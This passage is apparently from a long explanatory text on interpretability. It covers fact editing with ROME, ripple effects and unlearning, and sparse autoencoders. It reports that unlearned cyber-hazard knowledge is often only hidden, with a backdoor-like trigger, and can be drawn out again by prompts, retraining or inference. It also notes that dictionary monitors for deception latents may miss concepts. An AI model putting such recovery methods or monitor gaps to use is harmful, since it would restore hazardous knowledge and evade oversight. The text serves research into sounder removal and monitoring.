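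The group then tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, in the middle region that tracing had identified. The group took this as a sign that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

The paper became one of the most influential interpretability papers among alignment researchers. It appealed to them because the researchers had explained a mechanism and used the explanation to choose an intervention that worked. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spread the update over several layers and could edit thousands of facts at once. Some alignment researchers hoped that better versions might one day change a model's goals. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them.

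### Checking fact by fact

On average, causal traces are strongest in the early-to-middle layers, and edits work best there too. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and that is the place to edit, the two should also agree for individual facts. A fact with a strong trace at layer 17 should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

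They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, so that each case had some knowledge to locate. Their traces restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but the traces of many facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

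Hase and colleagues put both measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that is restored. For one prompt about the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so layers that restored it to 0.462 would score 0.5. The *rewrite score* is how much an edit raises the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.51 also scores 0.5.

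At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with strong traces at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The group then measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted the rewrite score across nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing to the prediction from layer alone.

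These figures partly reflect a ceiling. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The 94.7% of variance explained by layer may mostly reflect how badly edits to the last layer work. Paraphrase scores don't have this problem. Layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect raised the total only to 30.3%.

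Hase and colleagues got much the same result with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a form of tracing that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Location should matter most for these facts, but tracing added just 0.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

### Four attempts to rescue the link

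The place where a model stores a fact may have little to do with the best place to insert a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, each more like causal tracing in some respect. They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column of the table gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, that tracing added for any of these methods.

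| Task | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make a false answer more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring about the answer that the model gives when its subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer more probable when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

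Of these, erasure is the most informative for safety. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, it should help someone delete that fact, but it hardly helped at all. Only fact forcing showed a clear positive relationship. When fact forcing was done with fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance, though the layer already explained most of that. Fact forcing copies causal tracing almost exactly, including the noise on the subject, and has little practical use.

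An edit can work at a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues suggested that this is because information builds up gradually in the residual stream, and a strong enough change at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to do so. This is close to the earlier conjecture that any middle layer will work, but it removes the reason for tracing a fact before editing it.

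It remains unclear how interchangeable a transformer's layers are. Meng and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) for the finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

If edits succeed in many places, success in one place may be only weak evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines this for a model's general truthfulness instead of single facts. It starts from a known method that acts on *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention part. The model in the experiment, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads.

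The method trains a linear probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output to push the model towards truthful answers. This worked far better on the TruthfulQA questions with the selected heads than with random sets of 16, and the difference was much too large to be due to chance. By the usual standards, the researchers had found where the model represents truthfulness.

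To find the best possible edit at each location, they then trained a small change at the chosen heads to favour truthful answers over false ones, instead of adding a fixed vector. With this stronger edit, changing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as changing all the heads in a similar way. So did changing many of the random sets, including ones that had seemed useless before. The selected heads had seemed better because the original edit was weak. The researchers also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

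The random heads serve as a null model, like the random networks in the tests of saliency maps and probes. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be easier to influence from many places than a single fact about Seattle. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Still, the same reasoning applies to ROME. A successful edit supports a claim about one location only if equally thorough attempts to edit other locations fail. Meng and colleagues made part of this comparison by showing that edits at other tokens generalise worse, but the results from GPT-J count against a similar claim about layers.

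### What the replies concede

ROME still edits models, and its scores on CounterFact do not depend on any theory about where facts are stored. However, editing one answer can leave related answers unchanged. For example, editing the model's answer about which city the Space Needle is in does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's landmark.

Hase and colleagues also defended causal tracing. In their view, it shows where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, which is a separate question from where to intervene. Tracing had helped to show that MLPs matter at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average at that token, though they noted that comparing tokens fact by fact would give stronger evidence. They had tested only short English prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They thought interpretability would probably help with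 editing at some point.

This defence is reasonable, but it removes the second half of the original argument, in which Meng and colleagues offered ROME as confirmation of their tracing results. If tracing and editing address different questions, a successful edit cannot confirm a trace. Hase and colleagues list eleven other studies that checked a location by intervening there. Those locations may be right, but the interventions are weaker evidence for them than they seemed.

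ROME's algebra treats an MLP as an associative memory, and that idea has held up better than causal tracing's map of where facts are stored. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a formula, without any training, to build MLPs that store facts. They got these MLPs to work inside transformer blocks and could edit the facts without retraining. MLPs can therefore work as this kind of memory. The group calls its result constructive rather than mechanistic because it explains exactly how the constructed MLPs store facts, and MLPs that learn from text may store them differently.

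More recent evidence from single neurons counts against the most demanding meaning of "stored here", that a fact is held in one small place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. It found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model arrives at its answer.

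Their finding is consistent with ROME's success in editing a single matrix. A rank-one update can change the contribution of every neuron in a layer, just as both columns of the matrix changed in the toy example, so an edit confined to one layer can still involve thousands of neurons. A neuron can also contribute to several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, though neither fact is stored in that neuron alone.

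## Changed, forgotten or only hidden: edited and unlearned facts

The argument over ROME was about where an edit works, which is a separate question from what a working edit does to the fact. If a model used to answer "Paris" and now answers "Rome", the fact has *changed* only if the answers that follow from it have changed too. A fact is *forgotten* if rewording the question or examining the activations recovers it no more easily than from a model that never learned it. This comparison is needed because a capable model may guess or deduce a fact without having learned it.

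*Model editing* aims to change facts that a model has learned. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private details or information that helps with cyberattacks. Early tests of both mostly checked the model's answers to set questions, and harder tests later gave much worse results.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. If the fact has really changed, the model should now answer like this:

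| Question | Answer after the edit | Different from before? |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Yes |
| Which city is *La Dame de Fer* (its French nickname) in? | Rome | Yes |
| Where is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome | Yes |
| Which currency do visitors pay in? | Euros | No, because both countries use it |
| How tall is the tower? | 330 metres | No |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | No |
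| Which city is the Colosseum in? | Rome | No |

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome leaves some questions without a clear answer. Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, and the edit doesn't establish whether the fair was also in Rome or someone moved the tower later.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences *ripple effects*. They write a model's knowledge as a set of triplets, each with a subject $e$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$. An edit replaces one object:

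$$\delta: (e, r, o) \to (e, r, o^*)$$

Here $e$ is the Eiffel Tower, $r$ is "city", $o$ is Paris and $o^*$ is Rome. The ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triplets that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The edit's severity is the number of triplets in this set. Moving the city of Rome to France would be far more severe than moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, because the Colosseum would also be in France and Romans might speak another language.

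ROME's benchmark, CounterFact, did not test whether an edit also changed the facts that follow from it, so Cohen and colleagues built a set of 5,000 edits with questions about facts at most two steps away from the edited one. Their six criteria cover logical consequences, chains of facts that pass through the edit in either direction, other names for the subject, and two kinds of facts that should stay the same. The three editing methods they tested on five language models usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Results were better on larger models, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors.

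The best scores came from a baseline that stated the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. This suggests that the trouble had more to do with the edits than with the models' ability to reason about a changed fact. Even the baseline left plenty of room for improvement, and new remedies were still appearing in 2026, such as the one in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

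A different approach is to train the model further on artificial documents that treat the new fact as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that this sometimes implants what they regard as a genuine belief.

### From 96% to 38.5%

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) disputed that editing methods could change the target fact itself, which the work on ripple effects had not questioned. Yang, Sun and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the ones that a model had got wrong. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, then answered an average of 38.5% of these correctly, compared with a success rate of about 96% in earlier evaluations.

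Harder questions explain little of this gap. When the group scored edits on its own dataset in the usual way, the average across three models was 95.6%, but realistic scoring lowered it to 38.9%. On CounterFact, the same change in scoring lowered the average from 96.5% to 55.7%.

The usual tests had helped the model by feeding it the right answer word by word, a method called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert". The test marks that word wrong but replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word. The model may well continue with "Conrad Röntgen" and score two out of three. In ordinary use, it would have to continue from "Albert".

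The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked on which date April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began "April 1st" but then said that this date ends at noon on April 2nd. The usual test would have scored only "April 1st".

Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions to measure the effect of each shortcut. The table covers two methods from the previous section and WISE, which stores its edits in an added memory module. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in per cent.

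| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (customary test) | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Put instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Have another language model judge the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

For all three methods, the largest drop comes from letting the model decide when to stop, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Such a model has arguably learned the new fact, but nobody could use it to answer questions. The 38.5% is therefore a fair estimate of how often an edit produced a usable answer, though it probably underestimates how often the model learned the new fact.

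The average also combines methods that performed very differently. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a form of fine-tuning scored 61.1% and a corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, while GRACE, another method with an added memory, whose earlier reported score was near-perfect, scored 1.2%. ROME still reached 84% to 88% on CounterFact under realistic scoring, so the claim that it can change a model's answer was only narrowed.

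### A thousand edits in a row

All these figures come from models with a single edit. Keeping a model up to date would require many edits, one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the damage came in two phases. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly stopped producing coherent text, and further edits no longer worked.

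The toy memory in the derivation of ROME shows one way this could happen. Editing it to place the Space Needle in Paris also moved another Seattle landmark most of the way there. The next edit would start from a matrix that already contained this error and would add more.

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate under realistic scoring fell to about 9%. ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each of the three models, and the models kept at most 2.8% of their answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its edits worked. Fine-tuning had the highest success rate, about 40%, but heavily damaged other knowledge. MEMIT worked better when it made all the edits at once, but no method reached 30% for 1,000 edits made this way.

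### How researchers first scored unlearning

Researchers judged unlearning in a similar way. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,987 on cybersecurity in a part called WMDP-cyber. *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering*, which introduced a widely used method called RMU, defined the goal as lowering a model's accuracy on WMDP while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that fell to 25% seemed to have lost the knowledge, but the training might only have disrupted how it answers such questions.

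Another benchmark, TOFU, has a better comparison. It contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, make it unlearn a few authors, and compare it with a model never trained on those authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) did this for two authors with a small Llama model. Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 on *forget quality*, which measures how closely the two models' behaviour matches on plain questions.

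The group then used prompts designed to draw out the missing information. Depending on the method, 72.8% to 84.3% of the responses leaked some of it, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), which announced the study, describes a gap between information appearing forgotten and being hard to recover.

The exact percentages are less certain than the gap. An automated judge classified answers as leaks using a low threshold, and its verdicts matched human assessment in seven of the ten cases that the group checked by hand. Some prompts also supplied part of the context. A model that was never trained on the two authors is therefore the right baseline for both the attacks and the plain questions, because anything it "leaks" must come from the prompt or from a guess.

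A simple argument explains why tests of a model's output can't show that it has forgotten something. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $H$ the model's activations and $Y$ its output. Since the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the output cannot carry more information about $S$ than the activations do:

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;H)$$

Suppose an activation is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, and unlearning makes the last layer multiply that activation by zero. The output now reveals nothing about whether the statement is true, but the activation is unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives bounds for this situation using mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Changing only the decoder, the stage that turns activations into words, can bring the mutual information between the fact and the output close to zero while the mutual information between the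 fact and the activations stays above a positive minimum. The paper therefore counts a fact as unlearned only if it cannot be recovered from either the output or the activations.

### What unlearned models still contain

In a November 2026 case study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Other researchers had trained these models to do badly on WMDP-cyber. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

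A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), gives the main figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers, using only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of those questions. A model that had lost the knowledge would put the right answer first on about a quarter of them, or somewhat more if the wording gave hints.

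The other nine models did not pass this test, but that does not prove they forgot the knowledge. Their training may have removed it, or may have hidden it from this test as well.

Shone and Dunlap found two main patterns inside the models. In one, training had installed something like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Text about cybersecurity triggered it, disrupting the model's processing. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test seemed to work this way. In the other pattern, the model appeared to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for five languages. Unlearning barely changed the activations until the last third of the layers.

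Researchers had suspected this for some time. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, argued that RMU mostly fills the residual stream with junk when the text is hazardous. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retaught models some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on other lost facts, which nobody could deduce from the retaught ones, rose to 88% of its level before unlearning. This is strong evidence that the models still contained them. Shone and Dunlap added an account of how the hiding works.

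A model can also recover a fact it no longer stores by inferring it from others. Suppose a model unlearns that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but still stores the facts that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. It can then work out where the tower is. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that unlearned facts can often be reconstructed this way. This is the ripple problem in reverse, since the related facts undo the unlearning instead of failing to follow an edit.

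### When hiding is enough

Hidden knowledge is a smaller problem when a company runs a chatbot on its own servers and nobody outside can access the weights. The company may only need the model to withhold hazardous answers from ordinary users, and it can add other safeguards. Gupta and colleagues found some support for using unlearning this way. When they asked plain questions about the two unlearned authors in seven languages other than English, only 2.95% of the responses leaked information.

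*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also tested invented facts, but with a different method, and its result was less reassuring. Asking in another language could change whether unlearning appeared to have worked. The two results are compatible, because some methods may carry over between languages better than others, but they mean that a developer can't rely on a general claim that a model has forgotten something. The paper recommends that benchmarks report which ways of retrieving the information researchers have tried.

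Hiding knowledge is a poor defence for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can retrain it. It also doesn't fulfil a promise to delete someone's personal data. Hidden knowledge can return even without an attacker. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which a little further training, or compressing the model to save memory, revealed supposedly forgotten information. A developer who relies on hiding would have to repeat the tests after every such change. The paper's objection to the term "unlearning" is fair, because the word suggests a permanence that most of these methods have not shown.

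### Methods that aim at removal

Some newer methods try to remove more of what supports a fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* maps the facts from which a model could reconstruct the target fact and looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would cut every route to it. In its experiments, unlearning these supporting facts along with the target produced much deeper forgetting than unlearning the target alone.

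*Mechanistic Unlearning* found that the robustness of both edits and unlearning depended strongly on how researchers had chosen which parts of the network to train. This restores some of the importance of location. Hase and colleagues had shown that causal tracing is almost no help in predicting where an edit will succeed, but they did not measure how well the edit would survive attempts to undo it.

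The most promising results come from methods that prepare for removal during the model's initial training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that collect the knowledge from a particular source in a separate module, called a sink. In one experiment the source was the Harry Potter books. Given the opening of the first book, the model continued with names such as Hogwarts when the sink was on, but with a passage about a city council and an association of colleges when it was off. More importantly, the model with its sink off matched a model trained without the books, both in how well it predicted their text and in a test of whether it could produce knowledge from them. A model trained without the books is the right comparison for forgetting, although matching it on these two measures does not rule out recovering the knowledge by other means.

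Anthropic has tested a similar idea, called GRAM, for knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Developers can switch modules on or off to control what the model knows. Anthropic presents GRAM as early research. It has not tested the method on the largest models or used it in Claude, and its tests measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks.

Such methods also require developers to decide before training which knowledge they may want to remove, and some of it may not be separable from knowledge they want to keep. On a small scale, switching off the neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel would affect a harmless fact as well as the hazardous subject. Anthropic's researchers warn that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

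## What sparse autoencoders were said to find

The neuron that adds "John" is a poor unit for explaining a model or removing something from it. If the superposition hypothesis is right, such neurons are common, and each concept is represented by a direction across many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to recover those directions. It represents a model's activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a *latent*, though many papers call it a feature.

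Suppose a latent is active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge. People have made four claims about latents like this one. The first is that it is *easy to describe*, meaning that a short label predicts when it will be active. The second is that it represents a concept *the model uses*, so changing the latent's activation changes what the model writes. The third is that it is a *basic unit*, which any good SAE trained on the same model would find. The fourth is that it belongs to a *complete inventory*, so a concept missing from the SAE's dictionary is also missing from the model. A latent can be easy to describe even if the other three claims are false.

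### Rewriting an activation

Let $x$ be a vector of activations. The SAE's *encoder* computes a strength for each latent $i$ from a set of weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most latents can be off at any moment. The *decoder* gives each latent a direction $d_i$ and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

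$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average of

$$\underbrace{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The penalty adds to the loss for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It includes the length of $d_i$ so that training can't lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

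Suppose a layer stores three concepts in two numbers. Arabic script points along (1, 0), DNA sequences along (−0.5, 0.87), and Hebrew text along (−0.5, −0.87). An Arabic text produces the activation (2, 0). If the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with no constants, it computes 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0), the original activation. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give (2, 0), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But with $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one with a single active latent.

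This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. A text with both Arabic and DNA, each at strength 1, produces (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives each only half its true strength.

Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, or to what the model does with the activation afterwards. Researchers have to test both separately.

### From one layer to Claude

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Holding such latents at a high value made the model generate text that fitted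 their labels.

The group had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse, so it also rated typical latents. One member of the group scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The group regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable, and the median for latents was 12, far above the median for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each latent and judged which words the latent would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

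Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. The group also ran a null model by shuffling the language model's weights. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single word, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the core results on another one-layer model. Oddly, more than half of his latents were very rarely active, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights.

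Bricken and colleagues thought that much of the field's remaining work might now be the difficult engineering problem of scaling up. Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

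The Golden Gate Bridge latent came from the largest of these dictionaries and responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers raised the latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for addition made Claude give 3 as the result of a program that multiplied 1 by 2. In an automated comparison, 100 randomly chosen latents scored as significantly more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

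Forcing a latent far beyond its normal range shows that its direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally uses it. Templeton and colleagues got better evidence of normal use by switching latents off. They gave Claude the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and measured how much each active latent contributed to the answer "sad" rather than "happy". The two that contributed most were a latent for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

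### The hope of a complete list

Some of Claude's latents responded to deception, power-seeking, flattery of the user, bias, security holes in code, or dangerous subjects such as making biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues called them safety-relevant because they were "plausibly connected" to ways AI systems could cause harm. The 2023 paper had already suggested that a good dictionary could be used to monitor a network for a particular feature. If a dictionary contained every such concept, a developer could check which ones were active whenever the model did something important.

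Neither paper claimed to have such a list. Templeton and colleagues described their set of latents as incomplete, their safety work as very preliminary, and the methods for checking whether latents capture the model's computation as lacking rigour. They also warned against reading much into the mere existence of a latent for deception. Any model that can follow a detective story must represent lies in some form, even if it never lies itself.

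They measured how incomplete the dictionary was. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's latents were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. The group estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

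This is a serious problem for a safety inventory, because some of the most worrying concepts may be rare in ordinary text. A concept without its own latent can still be present in the activations. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for the city would not find a latent for it.

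### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary adds new concepts and also divides some of those in a smaller one among several more specialised latents, which researchers call *feature splitting*. The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

Splitting can reveal real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found one latent in their smallest dictionary for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the group until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. A still larger dictionary had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, which are less obviously separate concepts.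 The group conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that smaller dictionaries summarise, but allowed that there may be no correct number.

*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem because it makes a general latent unreliable. Suppose a text about San Francisco produces the activation (1, 0), and a text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces (1, 1), since it is about both the city and the bridge. An SAE could represent the second text with a city latent and a bridge latent, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 0.2. It could also use one combined latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 0.14. Both reconstruct the activation correctly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training tends to build the city into the bridge latent and leave the city latent off for such texts.

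Someone who checked only the texts on which the San Francisco latent was active would find that they were all about the city, but would miss other texts about the city on which it was inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2025). Similarly, in the 2023 results, the main Arabic latent missed several examples of the prefix "al-", on which a different Arabic latent was active. A latent for deception could miss a particular kind of deception in the same way. Templeton and colleagues had found it difficult to measure how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present, and made only a basic check of this for the bridge latent.

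If latents were basic units, separate SAEs should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random starting values, then trained a separate SAE on it. The typical latent had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a correlation of 0.72, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. In a later study by Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), SAEs trained on the same data with different starting values shared only about 30% of their latents. The two results are compatible, since a latent can have a fairly close counterpart that doesn't count as the same latent.

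Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that sparse autoencoders do not find the one correct way to divide up a model's activations. Different dictionaries can account for the activations about equally well, so the problem is not identifiable, a term Méloux and colleagues used for explanations in general. This undermines the claim that latents are basic units, but a latent from one of several possible dictionaries can still be easy to describe and correspond to something the model uses.

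### A random model

The null model in the 2023 paper had only one layer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE based on examples, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in new texts were the ones that activated the latent.

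In many settings, latents from random models did about as well on this test as latents from trained ones. The gap was larger for the smallest models, which fits the 2023 result, and narrow for the largest. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. But latents scored near chance in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network still turns the same word into a consistent pattern, so a latent can respond only to the word "nature", which makes it very easy to describe.

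Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a different measurement, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in the later layers, as expected if the latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. SAEs therefore do find things in trained models that they don't find in random ones, but a good description of a latent is still weak evidence that the latent reflects anything the model learned.

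### Known answers and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, so in principle they could match the directions perfectly.

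They tested four recent types of SAE. When all the directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. For one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The task was solvable, since the fourth type, *TopK*, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, found 99.9% of the directions.

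The group then made some directions much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. Almost all the directions found were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. The group notes that there is no general mathematical guarantee that such dictionaries will find the true directions. The failure to find rare directions also fits what Templeton and colleagues had found with the London boroughs. Unlike real concepts, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another, but TopK again did best on a benchmark with correlated concepts.

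For real activations nobody knows the right answer, so Korznikov and colleagues used null models. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model, whereas this group kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. It made three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: each latent's direction is random and never changes, but the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
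- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random, and only its threshold and direction can change.

The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. To test interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each latent and then predict which texts would activate it. To test probing, they picked the single latent that best indicated some property, such as whether a review was positive, and measured its accuracy. To test causal editing, they copied latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The table compares fully trained SAEs with the best baseline on each test.

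| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
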